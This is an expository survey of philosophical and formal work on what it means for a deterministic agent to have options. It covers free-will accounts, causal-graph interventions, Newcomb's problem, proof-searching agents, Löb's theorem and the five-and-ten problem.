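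Here is an example with four lawful physical histories and two agent-level states, "sitting" and "standing". Each letter stands for a different physical state.

| History | 9:00 | 9:01 | 9:02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a1, sitting | b1, sitting | c1, standing |
| 2 | a2, sitting | b2, sitting | c2, sitting |
| 3 | a3, sitting | b3, sitting | c3, standing |
| 4 | a4, standing | b4, sitting | c4, sitting |

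Suppose history 2 is the actual one. At 9:01 the physical state is b2, and the laws lead from b2 to c2, so physically the woman could only stay in her chair. Her agent-level past at 9:01 is "sitting, sitting". Histories 1 and 3 share this past, and she gets up in both, so at the agent level she could have got up. History 4 is irrelevant because she was standing at 9:00 in it. Her agent-level past therefore leaves open what she does next, even though the physical laws are deterministic.

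The mathematics works for anything we describe coarsely. Many physical states count as "cloudy", and some of them lead to rain and others don't, but clouds have no options. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adds two conditions for free will. The thing must be an intentional agent, which acts toward goals based on something like beliefs and desires, and these states must control what it does. Her intention to get up controls her getting up if she would not have got up without it and would still have got up with it in similar circumstances.

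The control condition is needed even for the woman in the chair. In classical physics, some extraordinarily rare arrangements of molecules that count as "a woman sitting in a room" lead to the air lifting her to the ceiling. If possibility required only a shared agent-level past, it would be possible for her to float up there. She would still lack the ability, because her floating would not depend on anything she intended.

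List's account has more trouble with agents whose beliefs and desires determine what they do. The agent-level state of the robot in the hall includes what each room is worth and how the robot chooses. If we hold these fixed, the robot goes right in every history where the hardware works, so it could not have gone left. List says that a choice can be predictable and still be a choice. He dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants, but he thinks he could order a beer. On his account, that is true only if he orders one in some lawful history with the same agent-level past, including the same dislike of alcohol. Whether such a history exists depends on how human brains work, and List hasn't shown that one does.

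### "All-in" possibility and the gap

Those who think determinism rules out free will object that free will requires "all-in" possibility, which means possibility given every physical detail of some past state and all the laws. (The name may come from Austin, who used it for a less demanding sense of "can".) On this view, histories 1 and 3 are irrelevant because the woman's actual physical state was b2.

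Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, considers why anyone should give all-in possibility this special status. One argument is that nobody can change the past or the laws. But in a history with a slightly different past, nobody has changed the past; it was different all along. Another argument is that a possibility becomes more real as we hold more actual facts fixed. Knowles replies that holding more facts fixed just makes "possible" closer to "actual". If we held all of them fixed, including facts about the future, only what actually happens would be possible, even if determinism were false.

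Knowles concedes that free will concerns what is possible in the agent's situation, so anyone who leaves out part of that situation needs a reason. Our ignorance of the microscopic details would be a bad reason, because people shouldn't become less free when someone learns more about their molecules.

List's reason is that the sciences of behavior need agents to have options. If every agent had only one option, it would be trivially true that agents always choose the option with the highest expected utility, and just as true that they always choose the one with the lowest. Knowles accepts this but thinks List leaves out the wrong facts. Suppose a man has two pieces of shiny metal and only one is gold. Which of them he can bend with his teeth depends on their microscopic structure, so we need to hold that fixed. But to predict which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van, we start with the flavors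 it sells and then use his tastes to work out his choice. If we had already used his tastes to decide what his options were, ideally only one flavor would be left.

Knowles therefore proposes holding fixed all the agent's external circumstances, down to the last molecule, and leaving a gap where the agent's desires, values, aims and character would be. An act is "gap-agentially" possible if the agent does it in some world that fits what is held fixed. This is much like cutting the lines that lead out of McCarthy and Hayes's "organ of will". The definition correctly implies that the robot could have reached the kitchen when the door was unlocked but not when it was locked, regardless of how much it valued each room.

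The proposal also makes sense of the common excuse "Anyone would have done the same in my situation", which works only if the situation doesn't include the speaker's own character. If it does, she is saying that anyone exactly like her would have done the same, which is no excuse. On this view, Martin Luther could have recanted, because his convictions belong in the gap. That seems a better verdict than the one suggested by Sekatskaya and Schurz's personality frame, which holds such convictions fixed.

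An obvious objection is that if determinism is true, the distant past, which is external to Luther, fixes what his convictions will be. Knowles answers that we should hold fixed all the external facts at the time of the act, but leave open enough of the distant past that the rest doesn't entail what is in the gap. This exception is not arbitrary, because we left the gap to find out what the circumstances allow, whatever the agent is like.

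The woman with the phobia is a harder case. Her fear affects what she wants, so it seems to belong in the gap, which would mean she could take a red candy. Knowles wants to count such a fear as an external affliction when it interferes with her true self, but has no account of what a true self is. Knowles also doesn't require that the agent know how to get the result. Kenny's card player holds a red card in any world where he takes the seventh card, so it is gap-agentially possible for him to pick a red one. Knowles suggests only that free will requires this kind of possibility, and doubts that it is enough. If a chemical reaction in outer space might go either way by chance, both results are compatible with a person's external circumstances, but nobody on Earth has a choice about it.

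### AI systems as choosers

List's paper on AI systems starts from the way we explain behavior. When we explain an agent's action by its beliefs and goals, we assume that it had several options, evaluated them and chose one. Models in decision theory have the same structure, so if we use one to explain an AI system's behavior, we attribute options to the system. We do this even in ordinary questions about machines. Someone who asks why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction wants to know why it kept going rather than stopping.

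List concludes that AI systems can have free will, in a deliberately undemanding sense, if we can best explain them as agents that choose between alternatives and control what they do. Deterministic algorithms don't rule this out, because they belong to a lower level of description. He doesn't think it follows that such a system is conscious or morally responsible.

A simple chess computer doesn't qualify. We can describe it as considering every legal move and choosing the best, but we can explain its play equally well with a function that takes each board position to the next and contains no alternatives. In a footnote, List mentions the possible reply that we may need the computer's scores to define the function, in which case we haven't really got rid of the choice.

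List is willing to attribute free will to a system so complex that nobody can practically explain it without mentioning choices. This comes close to making the system's freedom depend on our ignorance. He can answer that a good explanation is only evidence that a system has a capacity, much as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive. But we still need to know what the capacity is. Decision-theoretic models require a set of options, and a modeler who wrongly includes "fly" in a robot's set will get a false prediction, so something must make one set right and another wrong.

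### When an agent is wrong about her options

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asks what should count as an agent's options. Suppose an agent believes that her options are A and B, but they are actually A and C, and both B and C have higher expected utility than A. Decision theory shouldn't recommend C, since she doesn't know that it is an option, or B, since she can't do it.

Someone in a lift with two buttons could be in this position. She believes the lower button takes her to the ground floor and the upper one to the roof, but the upper one actually takes her to the fifth floor. She would like the roof best, and would prefer the fifth floor to the ground floor. "Go to the roof" is on her list of options, but she can't do it.

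Schwarz separates the acts an agent can perform from the options she deliberates about. His account of the acts has two parts:

- A decision is *available* if the agent would make it under some "possible variation" of what she believes and wants.
- An agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about that she does it.

A person who has fallen out of a helicopter can't avoid hitting the ground, because no decision would make a difference. A hiker at a fork in a trail would take the other path if she decided to, and she would decide to if she had different beliefs or desires. This is true even if her choices are fully predictable.

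These conditions give the answers we want for the robots. If the yard were worth 12, the normal robot would send "left" and get to the kitchen, so it can get there. The robot whose program deletes "left" would not send it, whatever the rooms were worth. The robot with the jammed wheel would send "left" but would stay in the hall, and a working robot facing a locked door would also fail to get in.

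Schwarz borrows from robot design to describe the options that the agent deliberates about. A robot's decision module selects a motor command, and the robot assigns probabilities to what will follow. If the floor may be slippery, it might give an 80% probability to moving left after a certain command and 20% to staying where it is, and it can revise these numbers as it learns. Schwarz suggests treating all agents this way, so that their options are labels, one for each decision they can make, that don't describe what the decision will lead to.

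The woman in the lift then has the right options but a false belief about one of them. Decision theory can prescribe the decision that leads her to press the upper button without prescribing that she go to the roof or to the fifth floor. Her judgment "I can get to the roof" is wrong because no available decision would take her there. Yudkowsky's account lacked this standard, which applies equally to a planner's mark on a state.

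An agent can still be wrong about which decisions she can make. Schwarz imagines a demon who watches a person's brain and will strike her down as soon as he detects that she is about to decide to turn left. She can decide only to turn right, but if she doesn't know about the demon, she will have a label for turning left too. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only to agents who have full control over their decisions.

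### Whether possibility has come back in

Schwarz's definition contains the phrase "possible variation", but he admits in a footnote that he hasn't specified what this covers. He asks whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation of the desires of someone with severe arachnophobia. The red candy example raises the same problem. For the robot, we can do without the word "possible", because the values of the rooms are numbers in its memory and an engineer can list the settings to try, but nobody has a similar list for a person's desires.

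List's function σ groups physical states into agent-level states, which can be done without deciding what is possible. The set of lawful histories needs more care. Nonsensical states on a planner's list did no harm because the search began from the actual state and never reached them, but List's definition counts every history in the set that shares the agent's past. If the set included a history in which a nonsensical physical state counted as "sitting" and led to "flying", it would be possible for the woman in the chair to fly. Somebody therefore has to remove such states beforehand. Taylor and Dennett's functions suggest how to do this without a prior notion of possibility. Each function assigns a single number to each point, so contradictory states never arise, and a law of nature is a condition that some of the functions meet and others don't.

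It is harder to justify choosing the agent's level over some other level. If we choose it because agents have alternatives there, we have assumed what we wanted to explain. List chooses it because explanations at that level work best, which is an independent reason. But those explanations start from what he calls "an agent's set of possible actions or strategies", in a passage that Knowles quotes, so they imply that agents have options but don't explain what an option is.

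Schwarz does tell us, and for an artificial agent with known settings his answer depends on two claims about what would happen, not on "could". We have to know which decision the robot would make if the yard were worth more, and where that decision would take it.

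## From "could" to "would" in deterministic programs, 2009 and 2010

Neither Yudkowsky's account of could-ness nor Schwarz's account of what a robot can do explains in detail how a program could calculate the consequences of an act it will not take. In *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts*, Anna Salamon (2009) planned a series that would treat Yudkowsky's topic more thoroughly by asking why anyone would design an agent that uses concepts like "could" and "should".

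### Could/would/should algorithms

Salamon's name for a program that chooses by comparing acts is a "could/would/should algorithm". It works in three steps:

- List some acts, labeled as the ones it "could" take.
- For each act, estimate the payoff it "would" get if it took that act.
- Take the act with the highest estimate.

Many chess programs and scheduling programs work this way, and people do too, at least roughly. A thermostat does not, and a planet does not either because, as one commenter noted, it does no computing that we could interpret as evaluating several choices.

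The definition doesn't require the list or the estimates to be sensible, so the robot whose programmer added "fly" to its list still runs a could/would/should algorithm. Anyone can write down a list of acts, so how well such a program does depends mostly on its estimates.

An agent may not need a list at all. Salamon imagines designing an agent called Joe to earn money for her. If she could work out the best response to every situation in advance, she could store the responses in a table, and Joe would never have to compare anything. For chess, such a table would be enormous, whereas a program that compares moves during the game only has to analyze the current position. Putting this computation inside Joe has no drawback as long as only his outputs matter. If the heat from his circuits mattered as much as his acts, a different design might be better.

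A deterministic agent choosing among five acts will take one of them, and it was never going to take the other four. The puzzle is that four of its five estimates are therefore about impossible situations. The agent needs a meaning for "if I take this act" that fits the rest of its picture of the world. Otherwise, it may conclude that if it takes the act, the laws of physics will have been broken.

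A commenter on the third post of the series, *Decision theory: Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, denied that the problem existed. The commenter argued that an agent that is still deciding does not know what it will do, so none of the acts on its list contradicts anything it knows, and nothing is counterfactual until it has chosen. Someone replied that all but one of the acts are still logically impossible. Both are right, because the first commenter is again using "could" in the epistemic sense and the second in the physical sense.

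The agent's ignorance explains why it can consider each act without noticing a contradiction, but the agent still needs a way to assign each act a value. In chess, the rules determine the position that follows any legal move, regardless of how the player came to make it. Outside chess, the agent needs some other way to decide which facts to use and which to ignore.

### Surgery on a causal graph

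Salamon turned to the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model of this kind is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable depends on the ones with arrows leading into it, its "parents". Her example has four variables:

- Season → Sunny?
- Sunny? → Number of people at the beach
- Day of the week → Number of people at the beach

The model also includes a probability table for each variable, which gives the chance of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

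We evaluate "if last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more people at the beach" by performing an *intervention*, which Salamon calls "surgery". We set "Sunny?" to yes, delete the arrow from "Season" to "Sunny?", leave every other table unchanged, and calculate the number of people with the day set to Wednesday.

An intervention differs from an observation because it deletes the arrow. Suppose half the days in the model are summer days and half are winter days, and the sun shines on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days. If we *observe* sun, the probability that it is summer rises from 50% to 80%, because most sunny days are summer days. If we *set* the variable to sunny, the probability stays at 50%, because making the sun shine would not change the season. An agent predicting the effects of its act should not treat the act as evidence of what caused it.

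A commenter pointed out that Salamon had called an intervention a counterfactual, though Pearl distinguishes the two. "I am about to take an aspirin; will my headache go away?" is a question only about an intervention. "I took an aspirin and my headache is gone; would I still have it if I hadn't?" is a counterfactual question, because the answer also depends on what actually happened. To answer it, we use the actual result to learn about whatever else was affecting the headache, then suppose the aspirin wasn't taken while keeping those other influences the same.

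"I could have done otherwise" is usually the second kind of claim in the aspirin example. Whether the robot could have got to the kitchen this morning depends on whether the door was locked then, not on how often people lock it. While the robot is still deciding, though, it is enough to consider an intervention, provided the model includes what the robot knows about the door.

### Three places to put the choice

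The method does not specify which variable an agent should set when it considers an act. Salamon showed that this choice matters by using Newcomb's problem, which the rest of the literature on these agents also uses.

A person faces two boxes. The small one contains $1,000, and the large one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the large one. A predictor, usually called Omega, is almost always right. It has already studied her and put the million in the large box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box.

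She can work out what she should do in two well-known ways. The first treats each act as evidence about the prediction. If Omega is right 99% of the time, she can expect $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both. The second treats the contents as fixed, since they are already in place when she chooses. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

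Philosophers who take both boxes do not dispute that they will probably leave poorer. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers a version with transparent boxes and maintains that taking both is rational there too, although almost everyone who takes just one leaves with a million. On Salamon's diagnosis, people who disagree about the problem disagree about which counterfactuals to use in working out what someone should do. Her could/would/should agents show how this happens, because they all compute "would" by surgery and differ only in where they perform it:

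- **On the act.** The agent sets the variable "my action" and deletes the arrows into it. The prediction was made earlier and is not an effect of the act, so its probability stays the same. This agent takes both boxes.
- **On the innards.** The agent sets the variable for its own circuitry, which lies between its senses and its acts. Omega scanned this circuitry, so different circuitry would have led to a different prediction. This agent takes one box.
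- **On the output of the algorithm.** The graph includes a variable for the result of the mathematical computation that the agent's circuits carry out. Omega made its prediction by running the same computation, so setting the result changes both the prediction and the act. This agent also takes one box.

The third placement comes from Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", a forerunner of functional decision theory. It leads to a different choice from the second in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player is a machine that runs the same algorithm as the agent but has never been in contact with it. The agent's circuits have no effect on that machine, so an agent that operates on its own circuits defects. An agent that operates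 on the algorithm's output expects the other machine to return the same answer, so it cooperates.

Placing the choice in the right spot also requires knowing why the prediction is accurate. A commenter imagined an Omega that predicts only from the color of a dot on each person's forehead. A red dot has always marked a brain defect that makes people say "one box" to any question, and everyone with a blue dot has always taken both. This Omega is as reliable as the original, but since the dot doesn't depend on what the person's reasoning concludes, the commenter thought she should take both boxes.

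Several readers were uneasy about the variable for the algorithm's output. One compared it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. The complaint was that an abstract computation, unlike one running on a particular machine, has no location, so it is odd to draw arrows from it to events. Another reader worried about hardware faults. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, the machine may return something other than its algorithm's result, and the agent should be able to account for this.

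Surgery on any variable that has causes raises a more general difficulty. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes a person who defects in a prisoner's dilemma. If we set her act to "cooperate", the model contains someone who is the kind of person who defects up to the moment of decision, and then magically cooperates. The model is inconsistent if it is supposed to describe a complete world. Lewis accepted a small miracle of this kind and put it shortly before the act.

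Philosophers' causal decision theories also leave some of this unsettled. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that they differ over how definite the facts are about what would happen if an agent chose a given option. The earliest versions assumed that each option would have a definite outcome. Later ones assumed only that each option would give each outcome a definite chance, or not even that. Schwarz is confident that two-boxing is right, but in *Why would you do that?* he admits that he worries about how exactly to state the theory that recommends it.

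### An agent that searches for proofs

Salamon's agents need somebody to draw the graph and mark where the choice goes. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, described an agent that works out for itself what depends on its choice. He credited the ideas behind it to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, and agreed that the result could be seen as a formal version of Yudkowsky's solution to the free will puzzle.

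The setting consists of two programs. The program `agent()` returns a whole number that stands for an act. The program `world()` calls `agent()` and returns the resulting payoff. Neither takes any input, so each has exactly one output. The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own, so it isn't missing any information. Newcomb's problem, with 1 for taking the large box and 2 for taking both, looks like this (lightly rewritten):

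```
def world():
    large = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    small = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return large + small
```

The agent goes through every proof up to some maximum length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. It collects each theorem of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U". It then returns the A from the theorem with the highest U.

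It finds a theorem for each act:

- **Both boxes.** Assume agent()==2. The first line of `world()` then sets the large box to 0, the second adds $1,000 from the small one, and the total is 1,000. So agent()==2 implies world()==1000.
- **One box.** Assume agent()==1. Then agent()==2 is false, so the large box contains 1,000,000, the small one adds nothing, and the total is 1,000,000. So agent()==1 implies world()==1000000.

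Neither proof needs to look at how `agent()` works. The higher payoff is 1,000,000, so the agent returns 1, and `world()` duly returns 1,000,000.

The code calls `agent()` once to fill the large box and once to make the choice. The assumption `agent()==2` applies to both calls, so nobody has to specify where the agent should intervene. An agent that intervened only on its act would in effect change the second call and leave the first alone. The agent would reach the same decision if `world()` contained two differently written programs in place of the calls to `agent()`, as long as it could prove that both return whatever it returns.

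Here "P implies Q" means only that P is false or Q is true, so it doesn't refer to possible worlds or to what anything could do. A proof is a finite string of symbols that passes a mechanical check. If these implications can replace statements about what would happen, the method avoids the circularity that Knecht suspected in Yudkowsky's account.

### Why the false premise does no harm

Logical implication may not capture what would happen if the agent acted differently. The agent returns 1, so "agent()==2" is false, and a false premise implies everything. Salamon quotes Goodman's example of a piece of butter that someone ate yesterday and that nobody ever heated. If "if" means only "implies", it is true both that the butter would have melted if it had been heated to 150°F and that it would not have melted. Likewise, "agent()==2 implies world()==2000000" is true. If the agent found a proof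 of this, it would take both boxes, hoping for two million dollars, and get one thousand.

Slepnev's explanation of why this can't happen is that the agent makes the premise of the winning theorem true by acting on it:

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof that agent()==2 implies world()==2000000.
2. No other theorem has a higher U, so the agent returns 2.
3. The premise is now true. Arithmetic can verify the result of any finished computation, so the system can prove agent()==2, and therefore world()==2000000.
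4. But with agent()==2, the code of `world()` returns 1,000, and the system can prove that too. So the system is inconsistent.

If the system is consistent, the agent never finds the proof in step 1. If it found a theorem with an even higher U, the same argument would apply to that theorem. The statement about two million is true, but the agent cannot prove it.

A commenter extended the argument to show that the agent finds only one payoff for each act. Suppose it also found a proof that `agent()==2` implies `world()==5`. Together with the correct theorem, this means that if `agent()==2`, then `world()` returns both 5 and 1,000. Anything follows from that contradiction, so a few more lines would prove that `agent()==2` implies `world()==2000000`. We have just seen that a consistent agent can't find such a proof. The extension assumes that the extra lines fit under the maximum length. Later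 work on the five-and-ten problem showed that other versions of the search were less safe.

### Why the agent cannot prove that its list is complete

An outsider who follows this reasoning can predict that the agent will return 1. Since the agent has its own source code, it might seem able to do the same:

1. I have found one payoff for each act, and there are no others to find.
2. Taking one box has the higher payoff, so I will return 1.
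3. So agent()==2 is false, and it implies any payoff I like.

If the agent could prove all this within its search, it would find a proof that taking both boxes yields two million. The mistake is in line 1. The outsider has to assume that the formal system is consistent to know that there are no further payoffs to find. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The agent therefore cannot prove that it won't find a theorem with a higher payoff for taking both boxes, and if it found one, it would return 2.

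The system can also prove what the agent returns by checking the whole search step by step, but that proof is too long for the search to include. If a proof that agent()==2 is false were well under the maximum length, the agent would also find the proof of two million, which the argument about the winning theorem rules out.

Another commenter proposed making the agent's rule of choice one of its axioms: if act *a* implies a higher payoff than act *b*, the agent does not do *b*. With the two theorems about Newcomb's problem, this axiom correctly implies that the agent doesn't take both boxes. But a false premise implies anything, so taking both boxes then implies a payoff of a billion dollars. That is more than the million for taking one box, so by the same axiom the agent does not take one box either, and the axioms contradict each other.

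McCarthy's robot used almost the same rule and derived "I can go left, but I won't" without trouble, because McCarthy's Result(*b*, *s*) refers to the same situation whether or not the agent performs the act. An implication doesn't work this way, since once the agent has proved the premise false, the implication is true whatever its conclusion. The rule that turns theorems into acts therefore has to stay outside the theory in which the agent proves them. One participant said that the agent should not know its decision while it works out what the decision influences.

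This is a more exact version of the reply Salamon received, that nothing is counterfactual until the choice is made. The source code determines everything, so Slepnev's agent is ignorant only in the sense that it lacks a sufficiently short proof of what it will do.

### Other agents, other worlds

The protection covers only the agent's own acts. Slepnev warned that an agent A that reasoned this way about another agent B would "fail miserably". If A can prove that B returns 1, it can also prove that B's returning 2 implies a payoff of a billion, or of nothing. A cannot make B return 2 by acting on such a proof, so no inconsistency results and nothing prevents A from finding one.

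For the same reason, the method does not explain how there could have been a fourth apple on the table. A commenter asked whether the statement "our universe could have a green sky" would then be meaningless. Slepnev answered that he had shown only how to apply "could" to oneself, and that someone might find another way to apply it to the world.

The world also has to respond only to what the agent returns. If `world()` could inspect the agent's source code or measure how long it took to decide, it could identify this agent and give it a low payoff whatever it returned. No agent does well in every world of that kind. Salamon had needed a similar assumption about Joe, that his circuits mattered only through his outputs.

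Slepnev called his approach "completely impractical" because a program that actually searched through all proofs would be too slow even for his version of Newcomb's problem. Where the calls to `agent()` are easy to find, a much simpler method is to replace each call with 1, run `world()`, do the same with 2, and compare the results. He conceded that his agent adds little to this method except when the code contains a disguised copy of the agent. He wanted to show that an agent with perfect self-knowledge can still consider actions it will not take.

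### True implications and what would have happened

Even for the agent's own acts, an implication may be true without establishing what would have happened. Suppose the search proves that act 1 implies a payoff of 5 and that act 2 implies 1,000. The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000. Slepnev's argument guarantees that the theorem about act 2 was correct. But a commenter noted that the argument does not show in any similar sense that the agent would have got 5 by returning 1. The only clear meaning of that claim is that the search found a proof of the implication.

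The commenter did not think that this would make the proof-searching agent choose badly. It becomes a serious problem if the agent has to rely on probabilities, as any real agent must when it can't prove exactly what its acts lead to. Here is the commenter's example:

```
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose that a module in the agent estimates how likely each implication is to be true, and that it gives 99% to both of these:

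- agent()==1 implies world()==1
- agent()==2 implies world()==5

The agent compares 1 with 5, returns 2, and gets 5 when it could have had 1,000. Both implications are true, the first because its premise is false and the second because it describes what the code does. Anyone who checked the module by counting its false conclusions would find nothing wrong. Slepnev replied that a module could therefore be both completely truthful and "evil", and that the difference between truth and provability seemed central to decision theory.

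Another commenter doubted that the everyday "could" depends on logic in this way. We can already conclude from the laws of physics that doubling the temperature of a gas in a sealed container would double its pressure, whether or not anyone heats it. On this view, an agent could perform an act if nothing except its own rationality prevents it. For example, an agent that could return 2 would do so if returning 2 were best. This is close to the test that separated the robot with the normal program from the robot whose program deleted "left".

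The reply was a case in which reasoning from physics seems to lead to a bad decision. Omega makes an exact copy of a person and has the two play a prisoner's dilemma. If the person imagines a physical change that alters only her own decision, the copy's decision stays the same, and she does better by defecting. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect, although each would have done better if both had cooperated.

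## The five-and-ten problem and its proposed repairs, from 2011

Slepnev's proof-searching agent was safe from false claims that an act would pay two million dollars, because acting on such a claim would have exposed it. A misleading proof that an act has a *low* payoff is harder to expose, because an agent that relies on it never takes the act. The standard example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill for an agent that wants only money. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that has complete information about this choice and still takes the $5.

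As before, there are two programs, and the agent has the source code of both (lightly rewritten here):

```
def world():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5: return 5

def agent():
    search at length for a proof, for some x > y, that
        agent()==5 implies world()==x, and
        agent()==10 implies world()==y
    if there is one: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. Since the $5 is not better, we would expect the search to fail.

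### How the agent comes to take the $5

Let S be the statement "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0", where "yields" is short for the implications in the code. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable, and the search is long enough to find the proof.
2. S assigns 5 to the $5 bill and 0 to the $10 bill. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
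4. Since the agent returns 5, "agent()==10" is false. A false statement implies anything, so the second half of S is true too.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the two programs, so the formal system can prove step 5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is valid, but its conclusion that taking the $10 has a low payoff is true only because the agent will not take it, and the agent doesn't take it because of the proof. The system can also prove directly from the code of `world()` that taking the $10 yields $10. The two results don't contradict each other, because together they imply that the agent does not take the $10, which is true.

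The same argument doesn't work in reverse to make the agent take the $10. Let S′ be "taking 10 yields 10, and taking 5 yields 0." Even if S′ is provable, the agent takes the $10 only if it finds no proof in favor of taking the $5, and the system can't prove that no such proof exists. The asymmetry comes from the agent's code, which treats 10 as the default.

### Löb's theorem

By Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because it seems that a reliable system should accept the conditional for every statement.

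The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then S." Logicians can build such sentences in arithmetic, much as a programmer can write a program that contains its own source code. The system can then reason like this:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then it is also provable *that* L is provable.
2. Together, L and "L is provable" imply S. So S is provable.
3. We assumed that if S is provable, then S is true. So S is true.
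4. We have shown that if L is provable, then S is true. But this is just what L says, so we have proved L.
5. So L is provable, and by step 4, S is true.

Limiting the length of the search does not necessarily protect the agent. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

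### Agents outside and inside their worlds

Demski and Garrabrant explain the failure by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which turns each sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. He can work out what any sequence of presses would produce without thinking about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve. Which act she takes is a fact about that world, and only one act ever happens, so it isn't clear what it means for her to choose an act that is better than the rest.

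The planning robot was in Alexei's position. Its transition function listed what followed from "left" separately from any facts about its program, so the entry stayed the same even though the robot always went right. The five-and-ten agent has no separate list, so it has to derive "taking the $10 yields $10" from the same facts that determine what it does. Once those facts imply that it takes the $5, they imply every statement of the form "taking the $10 yields...". The agent needs to treat both acts as ones it "could" take in order to compare them, but its knowledge of itself rules one out.

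A similar failure can occur when an agent reasons with probabilities. The agent might estimate the value of an act from the probability of each result given that act, P(result | act) = P(result and act) / P(act). If the agent is certain that it will not take the act, the numerator and denominator are both 0, so the conditional probability is undefined.

People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may believe something odd about taking the $5, for example that if she took it, she must have gone blind. This does no harm, since she takes the $10 anyway. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better act, which it never takes, so it never finds out that the belief is absurd.

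One proposed repair, discussed in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, is to leave the agent's source code out of the axioms of its proof system. Step 2 of the argument then fails, because the system can't derive what the agent does with a proof. A commenter objected that this restores the barrier between the agent and everything else. That is a problem because an agent in Newcomb's problem has to recognize that the predictor is running a copy of its own program. Benson-Tilsen (2014) makes a similar point in *UDT with Known Search Order* (UDT is updateless decision theory, the approach behind these proof-searching agents). We could get the right payoffs by considering every program that might stand in the agent's place when we evaluate an act, but the aim was to understand agents that can use logic to find copies of themselves.

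### Which proof comes first

The agent above looks for one particular kind of proof, which may seem contrived. A more natural agent would look for any proof of what each act leads to and then compare the results. For the two bills, the straightforward proofs are very short, so an agent that goes through proofs in order of length finds them quickly and takes the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that this may not hold when the world is more complicated. Suppose `world()` does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. An honest proof has to work through that calculation, which makes it longer. A spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it relies on the agent's not taking the $10 and can skip the calculation.

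Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten agents of this kind. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) gives a concrete case. An agent receives a proof from another program, checks that it is valid, and takes the act the proof shows to be best. Act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields 10. The other program searches for a proof of the statement "act 1 yields 5, and any other act yields at most 5". If such a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes act 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem such a proof does exist, so the agent takes act 1 and gets 5. Checking that a proof is valid therefore does not protect the agent from spurious proofs.

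Slepnev thought programmers could build such a supplier by accident, for example by having it look first at the acts likely to have short proofs. He added that if the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof. Good results would then be poor evidence that its reasoning was sound.

Benson-Tilsen considered an agent that stops at the first payoff it can prove for each act, and worked out that the argument requires this agent to know the order of its own search. To conclude "if I provably take the $5, then I take the $5", it must know that it would find "taking 10 yields 0" before "taking 10 yields 10". An agent that could make the same argument for both bills would prove that it takes each of them, which is a contradiction.

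He then calculated what such an agent does under any search order. For each act, the agent uses either the true payoff or the payoff it checked first. For example, if it first checks whether the $10 yields 0 and whether the $5 yields 5, it takes the $5. If it checks the highest possible payoff first for every act, it always makes the best choice. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees this for all payoffs.

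This helps explain why Slepnev's original agent did well in Newcomb's problem. It used the theorem with the highest payoff, so it would not have chosen a proof that the large box was worthless over the genuine one. But the genuine proof had to be shorter than the maximum length, and the agent's instructions included no rule for setting that limit.

### Taking any act you prove you will not take

Slepnev's 2011 version dealt with the problem differently, using a rule that Benson-Tilsen credits to Nesov. Before comparing anything, the agent checks for each act whether the system can prove that the agent will not take it. If it can, the agent takes that act at once. This rule is usually called "playing chicken with the universe".

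The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that says whether any given statement is provable. The argument for the rule also assumes that the system is sound, which means that it proves only truths:

1. Suppose the system proved that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would then take it, and the system would have proved something false. So there is no such proof.
2. Suppose the system proved that taking 10 yields 0. It can also prove that taking 10 yields 10. Together these imply that the agent does not take the $10, and step 1 has ruled out a proof of that.
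3. So the only payoff the system can prove for the $10 is 10. Likewise, the only one it can prove for the $5 is 5, and the agent takes the $10.

The agent never triggers the rule. It won't take the $5, but its own system can't prove this, so the system can't use the false premise that it does to prove arbitrary payoffs. Checking for the highest payoff first has the same effect. If the system could prove that the agent doesn't take some act, it could prove that the act yields the highest payoff. The agent would then take that act, or another one falsely proved to yield the same payoff, and the system would have proved a falsehood.

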